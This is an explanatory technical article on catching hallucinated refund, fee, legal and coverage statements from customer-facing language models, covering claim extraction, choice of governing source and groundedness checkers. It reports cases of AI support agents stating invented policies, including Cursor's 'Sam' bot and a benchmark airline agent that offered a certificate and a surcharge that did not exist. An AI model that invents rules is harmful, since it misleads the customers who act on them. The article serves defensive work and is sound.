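# Detecting hallucinated legal, financial and medical policy statements in LLM outputs before they create liability

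## What a hallucinated policy statement is and how it arises

A hallucinated policy statement is a false or unsupported answer from a language model about which rule applies to the person asking, such as whether a refund is due, what a loan costs, what the law permits, or whether an insurer covers a treatment. Companies, public bodies and clinics now use language models to answer such questions for customers and patients, and people act on the answers. Detecting a hallucinated statement means comparing the answer with the document that governs the question, preferably before anyone reads the answer.

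In a well-known case from April 2025, Cursor, the coding assistant of the startup Anysphere, began logging users out when they switched computers. One user wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", a bot, saying that Cursor allows "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted in eWeek). The email also described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). No such policy existed. The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025) reports that several customers received the false notice.

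The customer posted the reply on Reddit. Other users called the limit "asinine" and said they were cancelling, and one who ran ten machines at once did not want to buy ten subscriptions, as Fisher reports in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (2025). The company answered three hours later. NDTV's *AI Gone Wild* gives the fullest text of the answer, in which cofounder Michael Truell wrote "We have no such policy", attributed the email to a front-line support bot and said Anysphere was investigating a recent change to session security. eWeek reports that this change had caused the logouts. The company fixed the fault, refunded the affected users and began to label AI-written replies.

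The invented rule was easy to believe because a one-device limit would have caused the logouts users were seeing. It also came through the company's own support channel, where a made-up policy carries the same authority for the customer as a real one (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026).

### Own rules and other people's rules

A policy statement is a claim about which rule, right, price, eligibility condition, coverage or procedure applies to the person asking, such as "You can return the shoes until 14 May." "Your parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday" is not a policy statement, because its truth depends on a shipping record and not on a rule. The governing source of a policy statement is the document that determines whether it is true, in the version and jurisdiction that apply. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model in front of users, whether or not it built the model.

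Cursor's one-device limit concerned Anysphere's own rules. A deployer can change its own rules, or it can honour a false statement about them as an exception, for example by paying a refund that the bot promised. This costs money but leaves the customer no worse off. The deployer cannot do the same with statutes, insurers' terms or drug labels, because it did not write them. If a clinic's chatbot wrongly assures a patient that an insurer will cover a scan, the clinic can pay for the scan itself, but it cannot make the insurer pay. Nobody can honour a wrong maximum dose. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which Fisher mentions for misrepresenting local policies to small businesses, is an intermediate case because the city makes many of the rules, but the office that runs the chatbot presumably cannot waive them for one shopkeeper.

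The distinction also affects where the governing source is. A company's own rules are somewhere in its files, perhaps in several conflicting versions. Rules set by others are kept elsewhere, and their owners amend them without notifying every deployer that relies on them.

### Why models produce rules that do not exist

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. Developers first fit it to a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it towards answers that people or automatic graders score highly (post-training). Neither stage gives it a file of current rules to consult. A hallucination is model output presented as fact that is false or not supported by the source it should be based on. PYMNTS reserves the word "confabulation" for when a system fills a gap with something that sounds like policy,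 but "hallucination" covers those cases too.

Part of the problem starts in pretraining, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Their argument turns writing into a yes-or-no test. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, and make up a test that is half valid texts, drawn as in the training data, and half random errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier on this test: count a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let *m* be the share of the test that the model misclassifies. The rate at which it generates errors is then at least

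2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their true share. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If wrong answers also vastly outnumber right ones, a model that misclassifies a tenth of the test will err in roughly a fifth or more of what it writes.

*m* depends on the kind of fact. Models rarely get spelling wrong because it follows patterns. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show in a simplified setting that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training data contain no errors. A shop's return window is more like a birthday than like spelling, because it is an arbitrary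 number that appears in few places. Models do learn what return windows usually look like, so the wrong ones they give sound right.

Post-training reduces these errors, but most tests that developers use to measure progress encourage guessing, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, more than three quarters of the answers from OpenAI's o4-mini were wrong, yet it was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on four leading models of 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. Errors fell, but accuracy fell too, so a developer who chooses between models by accuracy would reject the remedy. Human graders also often prefer confident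 answers to hedged ones, and the automatic graders that developers train on their preferences learn the same bias, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

Training can strengthen a model's recall of its own false statements, which matters for any deployer that plans to train a model on its own handbook. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, November 2026) followed six open models through a form of training that rewards a correct final answer and ignores the reasoning before it. That reasoning often contained false facts, and the models' recall of them rose by 4.83 points on average, against 0.17 points for false facts from questions outside the training. The rise was almost the same when the model had retracted the false fact a few lines later. The models also became less likely to abstain on the same point. The effect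 was larger, at 5.66 points against 4.01 otherwise, where the researchers had first taught the models a closed collection of new texts, which is the closer parallel to a company handbook. However, those texts were articles and short books, and the test was multiple choice, so the size of the effect for policy answers in free text is still unknown.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every input. But a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues observed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of their later article. Such a model would be useless, but Xu's proof does not rule out a system that answers where it has support and otherwise withholds the answer, and a deployer can aim for that.

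### What supplying the documents does and does not fix

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The deployer stores its policies as short passages. When a question arrives, a search component finds the passages closest to it and adds them to the prompt (the model's input text), and the model writes its answer from them. A question about shoes brings up the returns page, so the answer no longer depends on what the model retained from training.

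*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that retrieval makes invented content rarer but does not eliminate it, and that nothing in the writing distinguishes it from the rest. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), an automatic judge flagged 7.1% or 11.2% of the text answers from a customer-support agent that could search a shared knowledge base, depending on the training method.

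Some of the remaining errors begin with the search, which may return passages that contradict each other or that are on the right topic but lack the deciding detail. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems, lists all three problems. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found in experiments that paraphrases of the same question retrieved different documents, and that this happened more often for questions on which the model's answers were unstable. Two customers with the same problem could therefore be told different rules. Even when the search finds the right passage, a model may contradict or embellish it, as *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) notes.

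An answer is grounded if the text given to the model supports it. That text may be wrong, outdated or incomplete, so a grounded answer can be false. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* defines faithfulness strictly by the retrieved text, so a detector that follows this definition will approve last year's fee if the search retrieved last year's fee schedule. An answer can also be true but ungrounded, as when a model states the correct fee from its training and no retrieved passage contains it. This still counts as a hallucination, because the deployer cannot tell it from a lucky guess.

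### Five kinds of error

Suppose a shop's returns policy is two sentences long: customers may return unopened goods within 30 days of delivery, and sale items are final. A model can get this policy wrong in five ways.

1. An invented rule: "Loyalty members get a 10% credit with every return."
2. A contradicted rule: "You have 60 days to return it."
3. A dropped condition: "You can return it within 30 days," in reply to a customer who has opened the box.
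4. An answer where the source is silent: "Return postage is free," although the policy does not mention postage.
5. A faithful answer from an outdated or wrong source: "You have 14 days," which was the rule last year.

Neither the loyalty credit nor the free postage is in the returns policy. A credit on returns would belong there, so its absence is good evidence that no such credit exists. Postage may well have its own page, so the returns policy cannot settle whether it is free, and the system has to search further or report that it has no answer.

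A statement that omits a condition is harder to catch than one that contradicts the policy. Every word of "you can return it within 30 days" matches the policy, so a check that looks only for supporting text will pass it. The error shows up only when someone compares the missing condition with the customer's situation.

When a model accurately repeats an outdated page, the fault is in the document collection, and comparing the answer with that collection will not reveal it. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) classes both fabricated rules and outdated information as "factual hallucination". That makes sense for grading answers, but the two problems need very different fixes.

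One conversation can contain several of these errors. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) analyses a benchmark run in which an airline service agent offered a customer a $100 travel certificate for being a Silver member, though Silver members had no such entitlement. The agent also misstated the policy on basic economy tickets and made up a flight, including a flight number and a $20 surcharge. The surcharge is a false policy statement because it is a price, whereas the flight number is a false record. The run still received full marks on the benchmark because the conversation broke off before the agent had changed anything in the booking database.

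*EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, treats a misstated fee or eligibility rule as a failure of faithfulness even if the customer's task succeeds. It still passes some conversations that fall short of its top rating, on the ground that requiring perfection in every run would be unrealistic at present, so a pass does not mean the conversation was free of errors.

### Wrong approvals and false alarms

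A check on a model's answers can let a false statement through (a wrong approval) or block or flag a correct one (a false alarm). Wrong approvals reach customers and can lead to legal claims, such as the one Air Canada lost in 2024 over its chatbot's refund rule. False alarms take staff time and leave people without an answer they could have had.

Research papers often report "false positives", which can mean either wrong approvals (errors that pass as valid) or false alarms, depending on which class the researchers call positive. Kalai and colleagues label valid texts "+" in their yes-or-no test, so a false positive there is a wrong approval. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026), the detector's label marks hallucinated answers, so a false positive is a false alarm.

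The definition of "positive" changes the reported error rate. Suppose a check examines 1,000 answers, of which 50 are false, and stops 40 of the false ones along with 95 of the 950 correct ones. Its false positive rate is 10% (95 of 950) if "positive" means hallucinated, but 20% (10 of 50) if it means valid. The share of released answers that are false may matter most to the deployer, and here it is 10 of 865, or about 1.2%. Published error rates therefore need to be restated in terms of wrong approvals and false alarms, with their denominators, before they can be compared.

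Benchmark labels need the same care. Some record whether an answer matches its source, not whether it is true. Under those labels, a check that passes a faithful answer from an outdated page is scored as correct, even though it has approved wrong information for the customer.

To catch such errors before delivery, a checking system extracts each claim from the draft answer, along with its conditions, and finds the governing source. It compares the claim with the source and decides whether the support is good enough. Then it either delivers the answer or withholds it, often by passing the question to a human.

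## Splitting an answer into claims and finding the source that governs each

One answer from a customer-service model may contain a deadline, a fee and an eligibility rule that come from three different documents. A checking system therefore has to split the answer into claims, or statements that can be checked separately, before it can look for the source that governs each one.

The method goes back to *FActScore* (2023), by Min, Krishna and colleagues. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported, and ChatGPT averaged 58.3%. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

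The score assumes that nobody can dispute whether a source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these assumptions fairly well. Company policies often do not, since a wrong deadline matters more than a wrong form name and old pages contradict new ones. An answer can also score 100% while leaving out the deciding exception, because the score does not measure omissions.

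### The steps of extraction

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a later method that is better suited to policy checking. Claimify runs three prompts on each sentence of an answer, and each prompt can include the user's question and the neighbouring sentences.

1. Selection. The model keeps sentences with checkable content and cuts the rest. "We are sorry for your loss" goes. A policy checker would keep whatever states or implies a rule, price, right or condition.
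2. Disambiguation. The model looks for words with more than one possible meaning, as in "They will update the policy next year", and resolves them from the context if readers would agree on the meaning.
3. Decomposition. The model splits the sentence into claims and rewrites each so that it stands alone. Context that the sentence only implied goes in square brackets, which lets a reviewer see what the model inferred.

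The selection and disambiguation steps need changes before a deployer can rely on them. Some selection prompts discard instructions. Factcheck-GPT, an earlier method, classifies imperative sentences as "non-claims", yet much policy advice is imperative. *VERISCORE* (2024) describes a similar fault in another method, SAFE, whose relevance filter removed checkable claims. In the disambiguation step, Claimify drops a sentence if it cannot resolve an ambiguity, even when other parts of the sentence are clear. That is reasonable for scoring a model, but when an answer is being checked before delivery, it leaves the sentence unchecked. The system should then hold the answer back or have the model rewrite it.

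The rewriting must also preserve mistakes. If the answer gives a wrong deadline and the extracting model corrects it, the check will approve the corrected claim while the customer still sees the wrong one. The extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) forbids corrections and requires each claim exactly as written, however implausible. It also limits extraction to ten claims per answer, a cap that a deployer would have to lift for long answers.

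Metropolitansky and Larson compared four methods of extracting claims with GPT-4o, using 396 answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The table's last column gives the share of claims whose true-or-false verdict changed when the researchers restored the missing context and searched for evidence again.

| Method | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable content captured | Verdict changed by missing context |
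|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |

VeriScore almost never misreports an answer, but it misses 44% of the checkable content, which then goes unchecked. DnD misses the least, but it adds claims that the answer did not make. With every method, more than a tenth of the claims had lost context that changed the verdict. The tests used general web questions, and policy sentences usually carry more conditions, so they may well lose more context.

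### One sentence, split well and badly

Suppose a bereaved customer gets this answer from an airline's model: "If you have already travelled, apply for the reduced fare within 90 days by completing the refund form." The governing policy reads: "Customers may claim the reduced fare on a booked ticket by completing the refund form within 90 days of the date of issue. They must do so before they travel."

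A good split keeps the condition on every claim:

- A customer who has already travelled can claim the reduced fare [for that trip].
- A customer who has already travelled has 90 days [from an unstated date] to claim it.
- A customer who has already travelled claims it by completing the refund form.

The answer never states that a customer can apply after travelling, which the policy contradicts, but it gives an instruction that makes sense only if that claim is true. An extractor therefore has to look for implied claims as well as stated ones. *CIG* (2026), which analyses group discussions, uses a prompt that asks for the claims a listener "would confidently infer" as well as the literal ones. Splitting the answer into claims also shows that a customer could misread the deadline, because the policy counts from the date of issue and a customer would probably count from the trip.

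A bad split breaks the same sentence into smaller pieces:

- The airline offers a reduced fare.
- Customers have 90 days to claim it.
- Customers claim it by completing the refund form.
- This customer has already travelled.

The policy supports the claims about the fare, the deadline and the form, and the customer's message supports the claim about the trip. Every claim passes, yet the policy rules out the refund promised in the answer, because the split turned "already travelled" from a condition on the other claims into a separate fact.

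*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested fact-checking methods on 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes in which true events had been rearranged to suggest false causes. FActScore, which checks each fragment separately, scored 50.45 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o mini, reading each text whole, did best of the existing methods at 64.23, which is still poor. The errors concerned the order of events in stories, but fragment-by-fragment checks fail in the same way when a policy statement is separated from its condition.

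*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps claims small without detaching their conditions. It represents the core of a claim as subject, relation and object, and attaches each condition as a labelled qualifier. The airline's promise becomes (customer, can claim, reduced fare) with the qualifier (time of claim, after travel). The verifying model then marks which part is wrong, so a reviewer would see at once that the problem is the timing. The *TriQua* score gives partial credit, so a claim with two qualifiers, one of them wrong, still gets two thirds of its points. A check before delivery should reject such a claim outright, because a 90-day deadline is wrong if it runs from the wrong date.

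### When splitting helps

Splitting takes time and does not always improve accuracy. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had annotators mark the evidence for each. On the unsplit rumours, the model's F1 score was 0.564, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken verdicts. Splitting raised the score to 0.627 when each small claim came with its own evidence and a correct human verdict, but lowered it to 0.549 when each came with the evidence alone. On another dataset, where the researchers repeated all the evidence beside every small claim, splitting lowered the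 score from 0.755 to 0.688.

It makes sense to split a policy answer where its parts depend on different rules or documents, because each part can then be matched to its own source passage. Splitting can also expose one false element among true ones. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), the claim was that a gene increases two proteins, "causing" the loss of certain neurons, but the word in the evidence was "delaying". The checker approved the whole claim, but when it checked the three parts separately, it rejected only the one about the neurons.

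A survey of formal methods for fact-checking, also titled *SoK*, found no criterion in the literature it reviewed under which breaking a claim into atoms preserves its truth. A cautious deployer would therefore check the separate claims and then the original sentence. The second check should catch what *The Warrant Gap* (2026) calls an "undercutter", which is evidence that supports a claim locally but is defeated by missing conditions or context.

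### Claims that are easy to miss

Some claims are spelled out only in the question, as when a customer asks "Can I still claim after my trip?" and the model replies "Yes." Claimify takes the question as input, but it joins any sentence of fewer than five characters, such as "Yes.", to the next one. A policy checker needs an explicit rule that turns a yes or no into a full statement, in this case "A customer can claim the reduced fare after travelling."

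Yes-or-no answers are common in policy questions and often lose a qualification. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) counts 143 yes-or-no questions among the 285 public test questions in ConditionalQA, a set about UK government policy pages, and 63 questions whose answers hold only under conditions. In a 30-case pilot on immigration, education and software, reported in Mohammadi's *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), an instruction to answer only from the supplied text stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from filling gaps with its own knowledge. The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "No", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". Writing out the "No" as "No job site allows bots" makes the lost "many" visible when the checker compares the claim with its source.

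The extractor can also miss a false premise in the user's question. A user who asks "I flew last week, so which form do I need for the reduced fare?" assumes that the fare is still available. The answer "The refund form" names the correct form but also confirms the false assumption. A question can contain more than one such assumption. *MedRedFlag* (2026) counts 1,875 in 1,103 patient questions whose premises physicians had to correct. The extractor should list each premise that the answer relies on and treat it as a claim made by the deployer.

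False premises are harder to recognise in use than in tests. The test prompt in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives the judging model the false premise and the correct information, and asks only whether the answer dealt with the premise, but a live system is given neither. Weak verification of premises also "degrades general QA performance", according to the full title of *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026).

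References to earlier turns are easier to resolve. "That applies to your return flight too" can't be understood without the message before it. *WildClaims* (2025) gives the extractor the conversation so far and the current reply, so that "It was released in 2010" becomes a claim about the first iPad. In a policy conversation, the history should also include facts about the user, such as a country or purchase date, because these may determine which rule applies.

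When an answer omits an exception, there is no claim about it to extract. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable words after researchers had removed valid entries or added wrong ones. Three Qwen2.5 models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong additions but only 10% to 38% of the omissions. Word lists are very different from refund policies, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in checks of AI-written clinical notes. Rewording the prompt or having the model vote several times did not produce usable detection, but listing the facts in the consultation transcript and asking about each one did.

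For policies, the remedy is to list every condition in the governing source and check whether the answer states it or the user has already met it. The airline's list would include "before they travel", so the answer would fail. This method works only after the system has found the right source, with all its exceptions.

### Which document governs a claim

To find the source that governs a claim, the system has to establish who owns the rule, where it applies, when it was in force, which document prevails if two disagree, and whether another section contains an exception. Ordinary retrieval doesn't establish any of this, because it only ranks passages by how closely they match the question.

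An insurer's own terms decide what it covers, even though a clinic's help page may summarise the rule in words much closer to the patient's question. A search for similar wording can also miss the right document entirely. In a test reported in *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), the question "What defines a SEV1 incident?" should have led to a company's incident-response guide, but keyword search returned an onboarding guide, a coding standard and a technical design record.

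**Jurisdiction.** Rules for different places often share nearly all their wording. *MARO* (2026), a paper on answering questions from Korean regional policy reports, notes that a passage can be on topic and still give the value for the wrong region or year. A retailer with a separate returns policy for each country has the same problem. If the user's location is unknown, the system should ask for it before looking for the rule.

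**Effective date.** *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a company changes "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to the customer's question. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with a search engine that held current and older versions of Wikipedia articles. An outdated document appeared among the top five results for 88.4% of questions, and a current one for 87.1%. Giving newer documents more weight cut the outdated share to 49.5%, but it also cut the current share to 70.2%.

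Outdated passages made the answering model less accurate. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.0% of questions correctly and gave wrong or misleading answers to 4.3%. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, correct answers fell to 81.1% and wrong or misleading answers rose to 14.1%, even though the prompt dated each document and told the model to prefer the most current. The smaller models did worse. All the models tested date from 2024, so current models may handle outdated text better.

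The newest document does not always govern. A customer who bought a ticket in March may be entitled to the terms that applied in March, and a policy that a company publishes today may take effect next month. Amendments often replace one clause and leave the rest in force. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) describes a building specification that was amended in 2022 and 2024. A station box now requires Grade 40 concrete, while detached retaining walls may stay at Grade 30. A similarity search returns the specification and both amendments without showing which clause replaced which.

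Documents can conflict even when all of them are current. *CAGE-1* (2026) describes a model answering a question about employee leave. The search returns an outdated page, the system's memory contains an exception that a manager once made for someone else, and the employee's location has a stricter rule. The current policy and the local rule should prevail, and a person should decide on any new exception. A deployer has to write down this order of precedence in advance, because similarity scores don't show which source takes precedence. However, a company's internal ranking may not bind its customers, as Air Canada learned when two parts of its website disagreed about refunds.

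Splitting documents into passages for retrieval may separate a rule from its exception. *KGCaRe* (2026) describes the government pages in ConditionalQA as nested sections that often refer to one another, and answering a question may require several sections. If the search returns "you can claim within 90 days" without the section on completed trips, the list of conditions will be incomplete and the check will still pass. The system should follow each cross-reference in the passage it finds and add the definitions and general exclusions that apply to the whole document.

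### Why the check needs its own search

The check that takes the least work reuses the passages the model answered from. It can catch an invented fee or a misread deadline, but not a failed search. If the search found only last year's returns page, the check will miss the error because it uses the same outdated page as the answer.

Searching separately for each claim makes the check less dependent on the passages retrieved for the customer's question. For example, the question "How do I get the bereavement fare?" brings up the form, while a query built from the extracted claim, "A customer who has already travelled can claim the reduced fare", is more likely to bring up the rule on completed trips. The search can also filter sources by owner, country and date. However, this method adds a query and a comparison for every claim, and it raises a false alarm whenever the search misses a passage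 that supports the claim.

Two searches of the same collection are not fully independent, because both can return the same outdated page. A difference between their results doesn't prove an error either. Sulpovar and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each over 1,060 synthetic documents. For 40 of the queries, a common type of vector search, which compares numerical representations of meaning, returned different sets of documents across runs. The researchers had rebuilt the index between some runs and used a fast, approximate setting, conditions they consider realistic.

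A register of approved policy texts organizes the collection by recording each rule's text, owner, territory, start and end dates, rank and linked exceptions. ContextNest, an open specification by Sulpovar and colleagues, covers part of this. It stores every version of a document, releases only published versions to the model, can require approval by someone other than the author, and logs which version each answer used.

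Limited evidence supports using registers. Sulpovar and colleagues wrote 30 questions on which a current and an archived document disagreed. Selecting documents from the register by type and tag led to 29 correct answers, compared with 28 for keyword search that included the archive and 27 for keyword search that excluded it, so the archive caused little of the difference. The sample is tiny, the documents are synthetic, and the lead researcher's company develops the software. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) shows a larger effect on questions about software that had changed. Ordinary RAG gave the superseded value in 15% to 40% of cases when it had to answer, compared with 0% to 3% for a system that removed superseded values before the search. For policies, recording end dates would be safer than deleting old terms, because those terms may still apply to old purchases.

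Someone has to keep the register up to date. Software can help by comparing each new document with similar ones already in the collection and flagging contradictions for a person to resolve, as *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes. But it can't detect a change to a statute or an insurer's terms until the new version is added to the collection, so a member of staff has to watch for those changes. If an insurer changes its rule on scans on Monday and the clinic enters the change on Thursday, for three days the check will approve answers based on the old rule.

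## Comparing a claim with its source by similarity scores, entailment models and LLM judges

Once a checking system has a claim and the passage that governs it, it must work out whether the passage supports the claim. The airline's rule on reduced fares, shortened to one sentence, makes a useful test:

- Policy: "Customers may claim the reduced fare before they travel."
- Claim: "Customers may claim the reduced fare after they travel."

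The sentences differ by one word, and that word decides whether a customer who has already flown gets any money back.

### Similarity scores

The simplest method compares what two texts are about. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The check then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors *a* and *b*:

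cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

where ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the texts have little in common. The check approves a claim if its cosine with the closest source passage is above a threshold.

Word counts can illustrate the problem in place of a real embedding. The policy and the false claim have nine words each and share eight, so their cosine is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. A correct paraphrase, "You must apply for the discount ahead of your trip", shares only "the" with the policy and scores 0.11. A real embedding model would score the paraphrase much higher, because it relates "trip" to "travel". But "before" and "after" also appear in similar contexts, and the rest of the sentence is unchanged, so the false claim would still score high and no threshold would reliably separate it from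 the paraphrase.

### Entailment classifiers and small fact-checkers

An entailment classifier takes the source passage and the claim together as input. It returns the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Since the model processes both texts at once, it can relate "after" to "before" and should rate the refund claim as a contradiction.

An answer usually has several sentences, and the search returns several passages. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, combines the probabilities into one suspicion score:

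1 − min*ⱼ* max*_d* P(passage *d* entails sentence *j*)

The formula scores each sentence against the passage that supports it best, then gives the whole answer the score of its worst-supported sentence. One false sentence therefore makes the whole answer suspect, as it should in a policy check.

In the airline's full policy, the right to the fare is in one sentence and the time limit in the next, so a checker has to combine them. *MiniCheck* trained a model to do this, using GPT-4 to write pairs of sentences that support a fact only in combination, and then a document containing both. Leaving out one sentence produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. *MiniCheck* also built a second set of examples by deleting sentences one at a time from documents written by people. The best version of the model trained on about 14,000 examples from these two sets, plus 21,000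 from an existing entailment dataset.

MiniCheck takes a document and a claim and returns a score, and claims that score above 0.5 normally count as supported. The score doesn't distinguish claims the document contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. In 2024 MiniCheck matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost. A later version with 7 billion parameters outperformed much bigger models, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

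When given several documents, MiniCheck approves a claim if any one of them supports it. An archived page allowing refunds after travel would be enough for it to approve the false claim, even if the current policy were also provided. The system should therefore give the checker only the governing source.

### Marking the unsupported words

Some classifiers label each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of the whole claim. Given the source and the answer, they return the parts of the answer that the source doesn't support, so a reviewer would see "after" highlighted. *RAGTruth*, a collection of answers in which people marked the hallucinated words, provides examples for training and testing. *CORTEX* (2026) classifies each token using a model's internal representations.

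A crude alternative is to check whether each word or figure in the claim appears in the source. This fails on the refund claim if "after" occurs anywhere else on the page. The same problem affects deadlines and fees, since the wrong figure for one rule is often the right figure for another. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), between 51% and 57% of the hallucinated values that AI agents entered when calling software tools appeared somewhere in the conversation, attached to something else.

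### LLM judges

An LLM judge gets a prompt with the source, the answer and an instruction, and returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. Sinha asked the judge whether the response was faithful to the document and allowed only the answers "faithful" and "hallucination". A capable judge should reject the refund claim because the times conflict.

An LLM judge's verdict depends heavily on how the prompt defines support. The prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) lets a model use its own knowledge, "even if unverifiable", unless the task requires an answer from the context. The refund claim would still fail because it contradicts the policy, but "Return postage is free" could pass if the policy doesn't cover postage. The judge in *HalluScan* (2026) compares claims with the context "and general knowledge". This is risky for company rules because general knowledge covers what airlines usually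 do rather than this airline's own rules.

FActScore and HalluScan both score an answer by its share of supported claims. So does *RAGAS*, a widely used set of RAG measures that *GSAR* (2026) describes. An answer with nine correct claims and the false refund promise would score 0.9, so a policy check should require every claim to pass.

### The cloud providers' groundedness checks

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell checks that a deployer can run on each answer. Their documentation explains the inputs and outputs but gives no error rates.

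AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a service that takes the source, the user's question and the answer. It returns one score for grounding and one for relevance, and blocks the answer if either is below the deployer's threshold. The refund claim answers the question, so its relevance score would be high and only a low grounding score would block it. In AWS's example, a bank charges 23.99% on late credit card payments, and an answer gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge. AWS classes this answer as relevant but ungrounded.

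The service's default tier lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, even a reasonable inference. It doesn't support conversational uses, but another tier does. Both tiers evaluate all the supplied sources together, so the deployer has to remove outdated pages first.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that treats each sentence as one claim and counts a partly supported sentence as ungrounded. It returns the passages that support each sentence in under half a second. The refund claim should therefore come back without a citation. The overall score is less useful because it roughly measures the share of supported sentences. In Google's example, an answer with a true sentence about the director of *Titanic* and a false one about its cast scores 0.54. The service can also score each sentence separately, and a policy check should use those scores.

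Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode that returns only a verdict and a slower mode that adds explanations, with separate settings for medical and general text. The service supports only English. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, it returns the exact text that lacks support, so it should be able to identify the faulty part of the refund claim.

Microsoft's service can also rewrite the answer to match the source. In one example, the answer gives an interest rate of 5%, while the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service corrects the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." A corrected answer needs a fresh check because the correction can leave out important details. This one omits the date, so the customer gets a wrong figure if the rate has changed since July 2024.

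### How accurate the checks are

In December 2025, Sinha measured how many false alarms a check raises when it is set to catch nearly all hallucinations. The main test averaged three scores: cosine similarity, the entailment formula above and the share of content words with no similar word in the source. Sinha used known hallucinations to set the threshold so that the check would catch about 95% of them, a procedure called conformal calibration.

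With that threshold, the check raised false alarms on 88% of the faithful answers in RAGTruth and 100% of those in HaluEval, another collection of test answers. On HaluEval, cosine similarity alone also had a 100% false alarm rate, even with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, as did a standard entailment classifier. A stronger combination of two entailment models lowered the rate to 57%. The check raised no false alarms on a dataset where Sinha created the errors by swapping in answers to other questions. Similarity can detect a swapped answer because it is about something else, but that doesn't help with the refund claim, which is on topic.

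Sinha then tried GPT-4o-mini as a judge on HaluEval. It flagged 7% of the faithful answers and caught 67% of the hallucinations. Part of its advantage over embeddings comes from catching fewer hallucinations, but Sinha estimates that embeddings set to catch 67% would still flag about 78% of faithful answers. Sinha concludes that reasoning makes the task solvable, but that is too generous for a deployer, since a third of the false statements would still reach users.

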